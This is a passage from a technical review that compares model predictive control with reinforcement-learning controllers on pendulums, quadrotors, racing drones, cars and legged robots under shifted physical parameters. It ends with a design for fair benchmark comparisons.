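| 2026 | Swing-up and balance for 300 seconds on new hardware | No parameters, limited access | Two MPC controllers | MPC (both) |

For 2025, the organisers wanted a controller that could bring the arm upright from any state. According to DFKI's *3rd AI Olympics with RealAIGym at ICRA 2025* (2025), each run lasted 60 seconds, during which the system switched the controller off and moved the arm to a random state up to 15 times. The score was the fraction of the run that the tip spent in the goal region at the top, and it no longer included energy or smoothness.

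Blanka Burchard and Franek Stark won both tracks. *Real-Time Model Predictive Control for the Swing-Up Problem* (Burchard and Stark, 2025) describes an MPC controller that predicts half a second ahead. It uses acados, a package of fast solvers for optimal control. The solver takes one optimisation step per control cycle and does much of the calculation before the next measurement arrives, which shortens the delay between measurement and torque.

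The acrobot scores below come from DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Simulation Results* and DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Real System Results*.

| Controller | Simulated score | Average score on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| acados MPC | 0.630 | 0.755 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.658 | 0.616 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.307 | 0.566 |
| VIMPPI | 0.648 | 0.364 |

The winning controller's average on the real arm was higher than AR-EAPO's best run, which scored 0.655. This is the best hardware evidence in the series for MPC over learned policies. However, VIMPPI, a form of MPC that chooses torques by simulating many random sequences, came last of the four, so the choice of MPC method mattered more on this arm than the choice between MPC and learning.

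The new task does not seem to explain acados MPC's win on the real arm by itself. Random starting states might be expected to suit MPC, which plans afresh from whatever state it measures, but the simulated contest also had random resets, and acados MPC finished slightly behind AR-EAPO there. DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Pendubot Simulation Results* lists scores of 0.799 for VIMPPI, 0.759 for AR-EAPO and 0.726 for acados MPC on the simulated pendubot.

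Small differences in simulation scores mean little. Burchard and Stark measured 0.508 for their controller on the simulated acrobot, but the leaderboard lists it at 0.630, possibly because of different random states or later tuning. That difference is four times the gap between the leaderboard's first and third places.

The organisers had identified the real arm's parameters and given them to every team, so the 2025 final did not test a large unmodelled shift. Burchard and Stark tested their controller with changed parameters in simulation, and it was weakest when the changes affected the passive joint, particularly its friction and damping. Coulomb friction significantly affected stability, and they left better handling of it for future work.

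The equation of motion in their paper has no friction term. Instead, their software by default allows up to 0.5 newton-metres of torque at the passive joint to compensate for friction. This made the real arm behave more like the frictionless model than it otherwise would have, so the win is weaker evidence of how well MPC handles unmodelled friction. Both winners also work at DFKI, where the arm was kept, and may have known it better than the other teams.

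### New hardware and no learned finalist in 2026

The fourth competition used a much smaller machine, with motors limited to 0.15 newton-metres, compared with 6 for the earlier arm. DFKI's *Benchmarking Global Swing-Up Policies on CloudPendulum Hardware* (2026) set out rules that would have made this the most direct test of adaptation in the series. Teams received no model parameters, only measurements of position, speed and torque. In the final, their controllers were to run on a pendulum with different lengths or masses, and would have had 300 seconds to adapt, swing it up and keep it upright.

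The organisers dropped their plan to change the pendulum after teams struggled in the qualification stage. The finalists could therefore identify the system beforehand and use the same values in the final. The original plan would not have tested changed friction either, because the motors' properties were to stay the same.

Only two teams reached the final, and both used nonlinear MPC, so the result cannot show that MPC beat reinforcement learning. DFKI's FAQ includes the concern that counting tuning time in the score favours model-based methods. That rule, limited access to the hardware and the missing parameters may have made the contest less attractive to teams that train in simulation, but the competition page does not explain why none of them reached the final.

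LAR's *Our lab wins both tracks of the 4th AI Olympics with RealAIGym* (2026) announced the winners, Nick Karydakis and Konstantinos Chatzilygeroudis of the University of Patras. The final score was the average over 16 runs, four on each of four pendulums, so the controllers had to tolerate small manufacturing differences between them.

Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis (2026), in *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, identified the masses, inertias and friction of the arm from experiments and used them in the MPC model. In their own trials, they ran each condition ten times for 60 seconds. They disturbed the pendubot twice per run and the acrobot once, each time with a random torque lasting a tenth of a second.

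| Machine | Success without disturbances | Success with disturbances | Median time upright with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot | 100% | 100% | 52.4 seconds |
| Acrobot | 100% | 70% | 41.8 seconds |

The acrobot results depended on friction compensation at the passive shoulder. The organisers had first banned this in evaluation, to make the task harder. They later allowed it in case no team could swing up without it, and reduced the score in proportion to the torque used. A team that used 0.005 newton-metres, the limit in Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis's controller, would lose

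$$\frac{0.005}{0.15} = 3.3\%$$

of its score.

The identified friction values help explain why only the acrobot needed this. Coulomb friction was 0.00305 newton-metres in the shoulder and 0.00078 in the elbow. The acrobot's controller could not drive the shoulder, which had about four times as much friction as the elbow. With the identified masses and lengths, the shoulder friction could hold a straight arm leaning up to 1.5 degrees from upright. Within this range, the elbow has to move sharply enough to overcome that friction before the controller can correct the lean.

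The MPC model already included this friction, but reliable control of the acrobot still required compensation. Knowing a joint's friction coefficient is therefore not always enough when the motor is in another joint. The compensation limit of 0.005 newton-metres was larger than the shoulder's Coulomb friction, so compensation could in principle cancel all of that friction.

This controller was frozen, because its model and friction values stayed fixed during a run. Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis plan to add online identification, but warn that the weights in the MPC cost might then need adjusting too.

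## Comparisons on cart-poles, quadrotors, legged robots and vehicles

Experiments on other machines give mixed results on which kind of controller copes better with change. In drone racing, reinforcement learning beat MPC by a wide margin. On a cart-pole with the wrong pole length, model-based controllers did better than a learned one. None of these studies deliberately changed joint friction. Some changed mass, motor response or pole length. Others left the machine unchanged, which makes them weak evidence about parameter shifts.

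### Tuning a classical controller as carefully as a policy

The most careful of these comparisons does not include MPC. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, compared PPO policies with a geometric controller on a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. A geometric controller uses fixed formulas instead of an optimiser:

1. It computes the acceleration that would bring the drone back to its moving target,
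$$a = -K_p e_p - K_v e_v + g + a_{\text{target}},$$
where $e_p$ and $e_v$ are the errors in position and velocity, $K_p$ and $K_v$ are gains, $g$ is the upward acceleration that cancels gravity, and $a_{\text{target}}$ is the target's own acceleration.
2. It multiplies $a$ by the nominal mass to get the thrust.
3. A second loop of the same form uses the nominal inertia to compute the torques that tilt the drone, so that its rotors push in the direction of $a$.

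This controller uses the nominal mass and inertia at every step, as MPC does, but it does not plan ahead or account for motor limits, so the results apply only partly to MPC.

The drone had to follow looping curves after starting up to half a metre off course in each direction. The reward had a maximum of 15 and depended mainly on the distance from the target. Each figure is an average over 1,000 runs.

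Kunapuli and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons had favoured learning in three ways, which they call asymmetries. They measured the effect of each using a quadrotor with a rigid arm whose tip had to follow a curve.

Training optimises a policy for the stated reward, but engineers usually tune a geometric controller by hand until it flies well enough, so the two have different objectives. Kunapuli and colleagues instead used an optimisation program to choose the geometric controller's eight gains, with the same reward as the policy. This raised the controller's reward from 13.5 to 13.8 and reduced its position error from 16.7 to 13.6 centimetres.

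The tuning task can also differ from the test task. Engineers often tune a drone's gains while it hovers, because a crash is less likely, and then test them on fast curves. The mismatch did little harm in this experiment. Gains tuned for hovering scored 13.7 on the curves. A policy trained only to hover scored 13.5, compared with 13.6 for one trained on the curves.

Previewing the target's path had the largest effect. The geometric formulas need the target's future motion to compute terms such as $a_{\text{target}}$, but many earlier studies set some of these terms to zero. Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the next ten points on the curve.

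| Controller | Reward with preview | Reward without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| Geometric controller | 13.8 | 11.9 |

If only the policy has the preview, it leads the geometric controller by 1.7 points, with a position error of 12 centimetres against 32. If both have the preview, the geometric controller leads by 0.2 points, so unequal access to the preview is enough to reverse the result.

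The researchers also checked four earlier papers that had tested both kinds of controller. In all four, the policy was optimised for the task's objective but the geometric controller was not. In one, the policy also received a full preview and the geometric controller an incomplete one.

With all three asymmetries removed, the remaining gap was small, and which controller did better depended on the machine. The geometric controller was slightly ahead on the drone with an arm. On a plain quadrotor, the policy earned a reward of 14.2 and the geometric controller 13.4, with position errors of 11.9 and 15.8 centimetres. The paper concludes that the geometric controller does better on reward, but this is true only of the drone with an arm.

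The two controllers also made different errors. The policy recovered faster from a bad start but kept a small permanent offset, while the geometric controller eventually reached the target exactly. Speed mattered most when the drone had to catch a ball with its arm. Given 0.79 seconds, the policy caught 65% of the balls and the geometric controller 30%. Given 1.99 seconds, they caught 99% and 97%.

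### Wrong mass and missing motor dynamics

Kunapuli and colleagues then drew the plain quadrotor's mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio at random from a 20% range around their nominal values. In a separate test, they added motor dynamics that the simple simulator had left out. Neither controller received the new values or a history of past motion, so both were frozen.

| Test | Learned policy | Geometric controller |
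|---|---|---|
| Nominal drone | 14.2 | 13.4 |
| Mass, inertia and thrust varied, no preparation | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| Same, after training or tuning on 20% variation | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| Motor dynamics added, no preparation | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| Same, after training or tuning with motor dynamics | 13.1 | 12.6 |

The policy led the geometric controller by 1.3 points when the physical parameters were varied, but more than half of that lead already existed on the nominal drone. The policy lost 0.9 points under the variation and the geometric controller lost 1.4, so the policy was more robust, but the difference in robustness was smaller than the 1.3-point lead.

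A simple calculation shows how a wrong mass can hurt the geometric controller. Suppose the drone is 10% heavier than its model. It then hovers below the target at the distance where the position term supplies the missing thrust:

$$e = \frac{0.1\,g}{K_p}.$$

With an illustrative value of $K_p = 20$ per second squared, the drone sags by 4.9 centimetres and stays there. The joint that has to hold its speed against unexpected friction has the same kind of steady error.

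The reported figures are consistent with small lasting errors like this one. The geometric controller's reward fell by 1.4 points, but its root-mean-square position error rose only from 15.8 to 16.3 centimetres. That error comes mostly from the recovery from the bad start, so a small sag adds little to it.

An integral term, which builds up a correction while an error lasts, could remove the sag. Kunapuli and colleagues tried one in place of the preview on the nominal drone with an arm. The controller scored 11.5, slightly worse than with neither the integral term nor the preview.

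Preparing for the variation improved both controllers' scores by only about 0.2 points. Doubling the range to 40% lowered the geometric controller's score to 11.8, below its score with no preparation, while the policy's stayed at 13.5. The researchers attribute the difference to flexibility, since the geometric controller's eight gains cannot do much to compensate for a wrong model.

Missing motor dynamics had the opposite effect. In the simple simulator, thrust changes the moment the controller asks for it. In the realistic one, each rotor's speed $\Omega$ approaches the commanded speed $\Omega_d$ gradually,

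$$\frac{d\Omega}{dt} = \frac{\Omega_d - \Omega}{\tau_m},$$

where $\tau_m$ is the motor's time constant, and each motor has a maximum speed. The policy's reward fell from 14.2 to 2.9, with a position error of 86 centimetres. The geometric controller lost only 0.7 points.

Kunapuli and colleagues think the policy had learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands, which works only if the motors respond immediately. Adding the motor dynamics to the training simulation solved the problem. As with static friction in the six-legged Saturn Lite, the simulator had to model the missing effect itself.

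The same two kinds of controller therefore rank in opposite orders depending on what changes. All of these results come from simulation.

### Drone racing and the choice of objective

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned policy with two forms of MPC on a seven-gate drone track. One MPC controller followed a precomputed minimum-time trajectory that specified the drone's position at each moment. The other, contouring control, followed a path but determined the timing during flight.

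All three controllers used the same simple drone model. The researchers tested them on that model, in a simulator with realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. The simulated tests started from 50 different positions.

| Test | MPC on a timed trajectory | Contouring MPC | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 44% | 76% | 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% | 85% |

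The controllers behind these success rates were unequally prepared, since only the policy had trained with varied thrust and drag and with the drone's measured delay. Even the test on the simple model included a 40-millisecond delay and random changes in thrust and drag, so it too tested the controllers under shifted parameters.

Two further experiments separated the effect of the method from that of the objective. In the first, Song and colleagues trained a policy to follow the timed trajectory, using the same quadratic cost as MPC. MPC tracked the trajectory more closely than the policy in both the simple and the realistic simulator. With realistic aerodynamics, both controllers failed to fly the course properly, so learning was no more robust than MPC when the two shared an objective.

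They then trained two policies without varying the physical parameters. The first followed the timed trajectory, while the second received a reward for moving closer to the centre of the next gate and a small penalty for fast rotation. In the realistic simulator, the first policy failed and the second passed every gate.

The timed trajectory is fragile because it uses all the available thrust. If the drone falls behind, it has no thrust left to catch up, just as the joint braking at full torque could not correct for low friction. The policy rewarded for progress did not have to follow a timed trajectory, and it flew closer to the middle of the gates.

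MPC can also leave a margin by planning with less thrust than the drone can deliver, but the drone then flies more slowly. In earlier work, a controller that did this completed every real flight with a lap time of 6.12 seconds, and a contouring controller tuned by hand at the track averaged 5.8 seconds. The learned policy averaged 5.35 seconds.

Song and colleagues write that classical optimal control cannot optimise the gate reward because the reward is nonconvex. Sampling-based MPC, such as the planner that pushed the T-shaped block, does not need a convex objective, but they did not test it. Their experiments show that the objective mattered more than the optimiser, but not whether MPC with a better objective would have matched the policy.

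The study also includes a small, unplanned test of weaker motors. The researchers flew a learned policy on a more powerful drone five times, for three laps each. On one flight, the voltage of an old battery dropped sharply and the drone lost much of its thrust. The policy flew more slowly but finished all three laps. The researchers did not test MPC with the old battery.

### Pole length and pendulum mass

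Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym*, a set of simulated test problems, so that researchers could run learned and model-based controllers under the same conditions. One test varied the length of a pole that the controller had to balance on a cart.

The model-based controllers were LQR and GP-MPC. GP-MPC is a form of MPC that learns its model's errors from data using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The researchers deliberately set the parameters of its initial model too high. The learned controllers included ordinary PPO and a version of PPO trained on varied pole lengths.

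Changes in pole length appeared to affect LQR and GP-MPC less than PPO, and training under varied conditions narrowed the gap. A policy trained against a learned adversary that disturbed its commands tolerated command noise but coped less well with changed parameters. Yuan and colleagues suggest that even an inexact model helps a controller generalise across similar machines.

The physics of the task also favours a fixed linear controller. For a light pole of length $2l$ on a cart of mass $M$, near the upright position,

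$$\ddot\theta \approx \frac{3}{4l}\left(g\theta - \frac{F}{M}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle from upright and $F$ is the force on the cart. If the controller applies $F = k\theta + d\dot\theta$, this becomes

$$\ddot\theta \approx -\frac{3}{4l}\left[\left(\frac{k}{M}-g\right)\theta + \frac{d}{M}\dot\theta\right].$$

The pole returns to upright whenever $k > Mg$ and $d > 0$, and its length affects only how it returns. This analysis leaves out delay and the need to bring the cart back to its place, but it suggests why LQR did well.

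The comparison of PPO with the other methods was also less controlled than the quadrotor comparison. Yuan and colleagues say that the controllers had different objectives and prior information, and that the researchers did not try to find the best settings for each. Their result shows that a model-based controller can tolerate a wrong pole length well, but PPO might have performed better with better tuning.

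More recently, *Learning When to Act* (2026) multiplied the mass of a pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor by 0.7 and by 1.3. Its learned policies had a safety backup that used one-step predictions from the nominal model. The backup intervened on 30% of steps with the lighter pendulum, because the pendulum moved faster than the model predicted. It intervened on 5% of steps with the heavier pendulum, and on at most 0.2% with the quadrotor at either mass.

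The model-based controller in the comparison was a fixed LQR controller, not MPC. At one setting of its time interval, it failed on both the pendulum and the cart-pole at nominal mass but succeeded when the mass was 30% higher. The heavier machines moved more slowly, which gave the controller more time. A parameter shift can therefore make a task easier, as extra friction did for the stopping joint.

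In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) also work on a cart-pole and warn that learned controllers can be sensitive to differences between the physical machine and the training model. They did not set out to compare learning with MPC.

### Racing cars and cruise control

In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) gave a learned policy and an MPC controller the same vehicle model and nearly the same objective. Both were designed to maximise progress along a 17-metre track without leaving it. The MPC objective had a few extra terms to keep commands smooth and help the solver. The researchers tested both controllers on a real one-eighth-scale car.

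Over 20 laps, the policy averaged 5.77 seconds and MPC 5.80. The 0.04-second difference is much smaller than the standard deviation across laps, which was 0.10 seconds for the policy and 0.17 for MPC. The policy's fastest clean lap was 0.08 seconds quicker than MPC's, but MPC strayed off the track less. The paper presents this as a win for reinforcement learning, though a tie is a fairer description.

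The researchers did not change the car or the track surface between training and testing, so the result concerns only the ordinary differences between a well-fitted model and a real car. The policy was trained with tyre friction varied by a standard deviation of 2%. Wider variation made policies slower and kept them closer to the track. Varying all the vehicle's parameters instead of friction alone gave worse results on both measures. Czechmanowski and colleagues point out that the policy had no memory from which to infer the car's behaviour, so it had to drive cautiously enough for every version of the car.

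They also trained a policy in a simulator where the steering and wheel speed responded immediately. On the real car it averaged 6.79 seconds a lap, 18% slower than the policy trained with the delayed response, because it steered too late. The same kind of omission ruined the quadrotor policy, but the car stayed largely on the track. A car can slow down and continue after turning late, whereas a drone that tilts late may fall. The researchers did not remove the same delay from the MPC model, so the test does not show which method the omission harms more.

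Another policy set the wheel speed directly instead of its rate of change, and differed from the main policy only in how abruptly it could change its commands. It scored as well as the main policy in simulation, but on the real car it often left the track by more than 20 centimetres and could not complete ten laps without crashing.

In the cruise-control study by Lin and colleagues, the learned policy beat MPC when the model was badly wrong, but MPC did better in another test. The policy had trained on gaps within 5 metres of the correct one. When the car started 10 to 20 metres too close, the policy's cost was 17.2% above the optimum, while MPC's cost remained optimal. This test involved an unfamiliar starting state rather than a parameter shift, since the car itself had not changed.

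The closest thing to a motor fault in that study was the simulated Prius reaching its power limit, which neither controller's model included. At starting speeds of up to 15 metres per second, the two controllers had similar costs. At 25 metres per second, the car could not accelerate as commanded, and MPC's cost rose much more than the policy's because MPC's command made a sudden large jump. The jump disappeared when the researchers removed the car's 0.2-second control delay, so it was caused by the delay and the power limit together, both of which were missing from MPC's model.

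### Pushes on a simulated quadruped

*Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control* (Akki and Chen, 2025) compared PPO with MPC on a simulated Unitree Go1, a 12-kilogram quadruped. The robot walked in a straight line at 0.5 metres per second while the researchers pushed it with increasing force until its body touched the ground.

| Direction of push | Learned policy failed above | MPC failed at |
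|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 520 newtons | 260 newtons |
| Backwards | 950 newtons | 330 newtons |
| To one side | 210 newtons | 290 newtons |
| To the other side | 250 newtons | 340 newtons |

The learned policy withstood stronger pushes along the robot's path, while MPC withstood stronger pushes from the side. After a fall, MPC could get the robot walking again, but the policy struggled to. The policy used about 40% less energy than MPC over the same distance.

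The absolute forces are hard to interpret. Pushes in the paper's other push tests lasted 0.2 seconds, but a 950-newton push of that length would accelerate a free 12-kilogram body to about 16 metres per second, so the strongest pushes were probably shorter.

A push disturbs the robot briefly but does not change its physical parameters. MPC also had an unusually good model, because it planned with MuJoCo, the same physics engine that simulated the robot. Neither controller had to tolerate errors in mass, joint friction or motor response.

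Akki and Chen tested the policy on slippery and uneven ground, where it walked more slowly and less steadily than on the floor it had trained on. They report no such test for MPC, so the experiment does not show whether MPC would have performed better. Such a test would still have been unequal if MPC had planned with MuJoCo's new friction value, because its model would have included the change.

### Faults, noise and unfamiliar commands

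Some studies with relevant-sounding titles do not test an unmodelled shift. In *Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control*, for example, Ahmed, Khorasgani and Biswas (2020) simulated leaks in the six fuel tanks of a C-130 cargo plane. The controllers opened and closed valves to keep the plane balanced.

A leak is a lasting change in the plant, but the researchers assumed the controllers received a correct diagnosis and an accurate model of the leaking system. They varied the sensor noise and the number of possible actions each controller could examine. When the sensors were noisy and each controller could examine only half the actions, the worst imbalance averaged 148 for MPC and 75 for a learner that kept updating during operation.

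The MPC controller looked only one step ahead, while the learner looked five steps ahead and retained what it had learned from earlier steps. A longer horizon might have helped MPC. The learner's memory is an advantage because it allows averaging over many noisy readings, but the comparison gives no information about how either controller would handle an unmodelled leak.

In *An Experimental Study of Two Predictive Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Dobriborsci and Osinenko (2021) compared two learning methods with MPC on a TurtleBot3, a real wheeled robot that had to drive to a target position. Both methods had a lower total cost than MPC. However, they also planned with a model, and they learned part of the cost function while running. Their advantage was greatest with a horizon of 0.2 seconds, where a learned estimate of later costs helps most. The researchers did not change the robot's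 parameters.

In *Shared Control of Robot Manipulators With Obstacle Avoidance*, Rubagotti, Sangiovanni and colleagues had a real UR5 robot arm follow a person's hand while avoiding obstacles. The learned controller did better than MPC when the hand's movements resembled the training data, but extremely poorly when they did not. MPC handled unexpected movements if they were compatible with its model. This agrees with the cruise-control result for unfamiliar starting gaps. The study did not test changed friction, which can also take a robot into unfamiliar states.

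### Why the results disagree

Sorting the experiments by which controller had prepared for the change removes some of the disagreement.

| Comparison | Change | Controller prepared for it | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, racing | Thrust, drag, delay and aerodynamics | Policy, for the first three | Policy |
| Song and colleagues, same objective | Aerodynamics | Neither | MPC, though both failed |
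| Kunapuli and colleagues, varied parameters | Mass, inertia and thrust | Neither | Policy |
| Kunapuli and colleagues, motors | Motor lag and limits | Neither | Geometric controller |
| Yuan and colleagues, LQR and plain PPO | Pole length | Neither | LQR |
| Lin and colleagues, simulated Prius | Delay and power limit | Neither | Policy |

The learned policy's largest advantage over the model-predictive controller came in the race whose conditions only the policy had been prepared for. When neither had been prepared for the conditions, the policy did better in some comparisons and the model-predictive controller did better in others.

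Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from how aggressively each controller acted. A slow motor response ruined the learned policy on the quadrotor, while a delayed response in the cruise-control study hurt MPC. In both cases, the controller with the more abrupt commands performed worse. The MPC drone that flew at full thrust and the racing policy that directly set wheel speed failed for similar reasons. Either method can produce an aggressive controller, depending on its objective, its limits and whether its model or simulator includes the motors. This explanation fits the experiments, but none of them varied only aggressiveness.

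"Model-based" also covers very different controllers. Some of these studies used LQR or geometric formulas, and the MPC controllers ranged from a one-step search to a nonlinear optimiser with a horizon of several seconds. The horizon alone can decide a comparison. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests without model error, MPC had a cost almost 15 times the optimum with a 2.7-second horizon, but within about 2% of the optimum with a 2.8-second horizon.

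The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that robust and stochastic MPC can account for model error explicitly. It adds that errors from a wrong model are strongly correlated over time, so treating them as independent noise gives the wrong range of predictions. Apart from GP-MPC, the predictive controllers in these experiments did little or nothing to account for model error, while several of the learned policies were trained with varied parameters. The results therefore compare particular designs, and the MPC designs were often the simpler ones.

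## How to design a fair comparison

Many of the experiments so far disagree because their controllers had unequal information, tuning or preparation. A fair comparison settles these matters before anyone trains a policy or tunes an MPC controller. As a test case, suppose the single joint from earlier sections has an inertia of 0.1 kg·m², a nominal viscous friction coefficient of 0.5 N·m·s/rad, and a controller that issues 50 commands a second. The test varies the friction coefficient from half to three times its nominal value, or from 0.25 to 1.5 N·m·s/rad.

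### A task on which friction matters

The joint should speed up to 4 radians per second, hold that speed, do the same in reverse, and stop at a target angle. Bringing the joint to rest would be a poor test on its own, because a controller with the old gain loses only 3.9% even at tripled friction. Holding a speed is more demanding, and reversing exposes a disturbance estimate that is correct in only one direction. Holding 4 radians per second at tripled friction takes 6 newton-metres, so a motor limit of 10 newton-metres keeps the task feasible throughout.

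Schulte and colleagues offer a way to check a task before any training. They run MPC with the nominal model and again with perfect knowledge of the disturbances, then compute

$$\kappa = \text{average of}\left(1-\frac{\text{cost with perfect knowledge}}{\text{cost with the nominal model}}\right).$$

For the chemical reactor with wrong reaction rates, $\kappa$ was 0.003, so better knowledge would have gained almost nothing. The whole check took about 9 minutes on that problem, while tuning and training the better of the learned policies took two and a half hours.

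For the friction test, the second controller needs only the true friction coefficient. In the stopping task with friction tripled, $\kappa$ is $1 - 1.275/1.324 = 0.037$. A value this low means the shift barely harms nominal MPC and leaves little room for another controller to do better.

### Four information conditions

The comparison needs a learned controller and an MPC controller in each of four conditions.

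| Condition | Learned controller | MPC controller |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows of the shift | Policy trained only at nominal friction | MPC with the nominal model |
| Both know its likely range | Policy without memory, trained on varied friction | Scenario MPC, or MPC with costs tuned over the same range |
| Both may adapt online | Policy with memory, trained on the same range | MPC with moving-horizon or disturbance estimation |
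| Both know the true value | Policy that receives the coefficient as an input | MPC with the correct coefficient in its model |

The speed-holding law from earlier shows how much the condition matters. With an assumed friction coefficient $b_0$ and a feedback gain $K$, the joint settles at a fraction $(b_0+K)/(b+K)$ of the target speed. Here $K$ is 2.69, the stopping joint's gain of 0.538 converted to these units. A designer who expects no shift sets $b_0 = 0.5$, while one who expects friction between 0.7 and 2 times nominal can set $b_0 = 0.644$, which makes the error equally large at both ends of that range.

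| Actual friction | Speed error, no shift expected | Speed error, range known | Speed error, true value known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | +9% | +13% | 0 |
| Nominal | 0 | +5% | 0 |
| Doubled | −14% | −10% | 0 |
| Tripled | −24% | −20% | 0 |

Both kinds of controller can follow this law, so every difference between the columns comes from the information the controller has. An adaptive controller starts with an error like those in the first two columns and reduces it as its estimate improves.

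Learned and MPC controllers should be compared with each other only under the same condition. The break-even claim from the cart-pendulum experiment relies on a comparison across conditions, between retrained RL and frozen MPC. Comparing each controller with a better-informed version of itself is also useful, because the difference shows how much the extra information improves its performance.

In the adaptive condition, both controllers should get the same amount of time on the changed joint, and performance should be scored from the first command. If the policy trains on that joint for an hour, the MPC engineer should get an hour of recordings from it and be allowed to refit the model.

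Elapsed time is information that is easy to overlook. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) examined a simulated agent that had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. A network with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than one without. However, the reward shrank with time, and only the network with memory could count steps. When a memory-free network of the same size received the step number, it came within 3.3 points of the network with memory on new maps. A policy with memory could gain the same advantage in the joint test by counting steps if every run reverses at the same moment. The reversal times should therefore vary, or both controllers should receive a clock.

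### Cost, limits, sensors and timing

Both controllers should be optimised for the cost used in the test. *safe-control-gym*, by Yuan and colleagues, makes this possible by using the negative of the quadratic control cost as a reward. A learned controller may need extra shaping rewards, but these should not be used to choose or score the final policy.

If the joint must never exceed 5 radians per second, the two controllers can enforce this in different ways, as they did in the cart-pendulum experiment, as long as both have the same limit and the tuning score penalises violations equally.

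Both controllers also need the same encoder readings, filtered speed and preview of the target. In the quadrotor tests by Kunapuli and colleagues, unequal preview alone reversed the ranking.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that changing the control rate or observation history changes the system under test. Yuan and colleagues ran their learning-based MPC at a lower rate to save computing time, and suspect that this made it more vulnerable to noise. In the joint test, both controllers should issue 50 commands a second, and each command should reach the simulated motor after a delay equal to the time the robot's own computer would take to compute it.

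### Tuning effort and the price of a model

Tuning can easily affect results more than the choice of method does. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that the choice of settings, such as the learning rate, caused more variation than the random seed in 92% of the cases examined. Among the best quarter of settings, the choice of settings and the seed caused similar amounts of variation.

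The checklist in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) includes the same tuning budget for every method, a published search range for each setting, at least five seeds for tuning, and different seeds for the final test. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the seed should not be tuned, which rules out training ten policies and reporting only the best one.

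For the joint, each method could get 48 candidate settings, with results reported for the best of the first 12, the first 24 and all 48. If the methods rank differently at these three points, the comparison depends on how many settings were tried.

Testing the same number of candidates for each controller can take unequal effort, because each candidate policy requires a full training run, while each set of MPC weights requires only a few simulated movements. Kunapuli and colleagues trained their policy for 200 million simulated steps, equivalent to about 46 days of flight, although this took only half an hour on one graphics card. Training adjusted 275,717 network weights, while the geometric controller had eight gains.

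Yuan and colleagues measured the value of a model more directly. Their learned policies needed around 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to perform as well as GP-MPC did before it had received any data. The researchers attribute most of GP-MPC's advantage to the reasonable model it started with.

Simulated steps and an engineer's equations can contain the same information, although there is no way to convert an amount of one into an amount of the other. If the training simulator uses the same joint equation and coefficients as MPC, 200 million steps add computing time but no knowledge of the real joint. A recording from the real joint can reveal stiction that the equation omits. The fairest approach is to give both methods the same equations, parameter ranges and recordings. The study can then report simulated steps, tuning runs, computing time and engineers' hours separately. Those hours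 should include building the simulator, because the learned controller depends on it as much as MPC depends on its model.

### The quadrotor study of October 2026

*How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (Dao, Nguyen and Le, 2026) tested several of these choices on a simulated quadrotor. It compared MPC with classical controllers but did not include reinforcement learning. The drone's mass, inertia and thrust differed by up to 25% from the nominal values the controllers used. In each 20-second flight, the drone followed a figure-eight and was pushed for six seconds.

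Each method started from existing settings that nobody had optimised for this task. The researchers tried 12 candidates per method, including the original settings. They scored each candidate on two flights, gave the best three a further flight, and kept the winner. A confirmation study extended the search to 48 candidates and tested the chosen settings on 50 new combinations of drone parameters, paths and disturbances. The table gives the average position error in centimetres for those 50 cases.

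| Controller | Original settings | Best of 12 | Best of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 38.5 | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| LQR | 29.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Sliding-mode | 109.6 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| MPC without preview | 38.5 | 37.0 | 35.1 |
| MPC with preview | 30.1 | 26.8 | 24.9 |
| Geometric | 54.4 | 34.1 | 34.5 |

Sliding-mode control, which steers a weighted sum of position and velocity error towards zero, moved from last place to first. Tuning only the favoured controller could therefore have made almost any of these methods look best.

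The search range also affected the results. Dao and colleagues had let one sliding-mode gain vary more widely than the other parameters. When they restricted it to the common range, the controller's error on the new cases rose to 22.8 centimetres, about the same as PID's.

The MPC results are weak evidence of how MPC performs in general. PID had an integral term and sliding-mode control had a switching term to resist the long push, but MPC had no disturbance estimate. It also had no preview of the target's path, so it planned as if the moving target would stay still for the next half second. In a separate smooth manoeuvre, preview reduced its error from 16.9 to 0.3 centimetres.

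Computing time had a larger effect. In another test, four versions of MPC completed a manoeuvre in which the target jumped by 2.9 metres when their commands took effect instantly. Dao and colleagues then measured how long each command took to compute and repeated the flights with those delays. If a command took longer than the 20-millisecond control period, the drone kept following the previous command. Three of the four versions failed with the delays from a desktop computer, and all four failed with those from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer.

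The failures came from a few very slow calculations. Average computing time would not have revealed the problem, because typical commands took 2 or 3 milliseconds. In one failed flight, 13 of 178 commands were late. Another version had about 1.5% of its commands late on both computers, but it failed only with the Raspberry Pi's delays, where the late commands came just after the target jumped.

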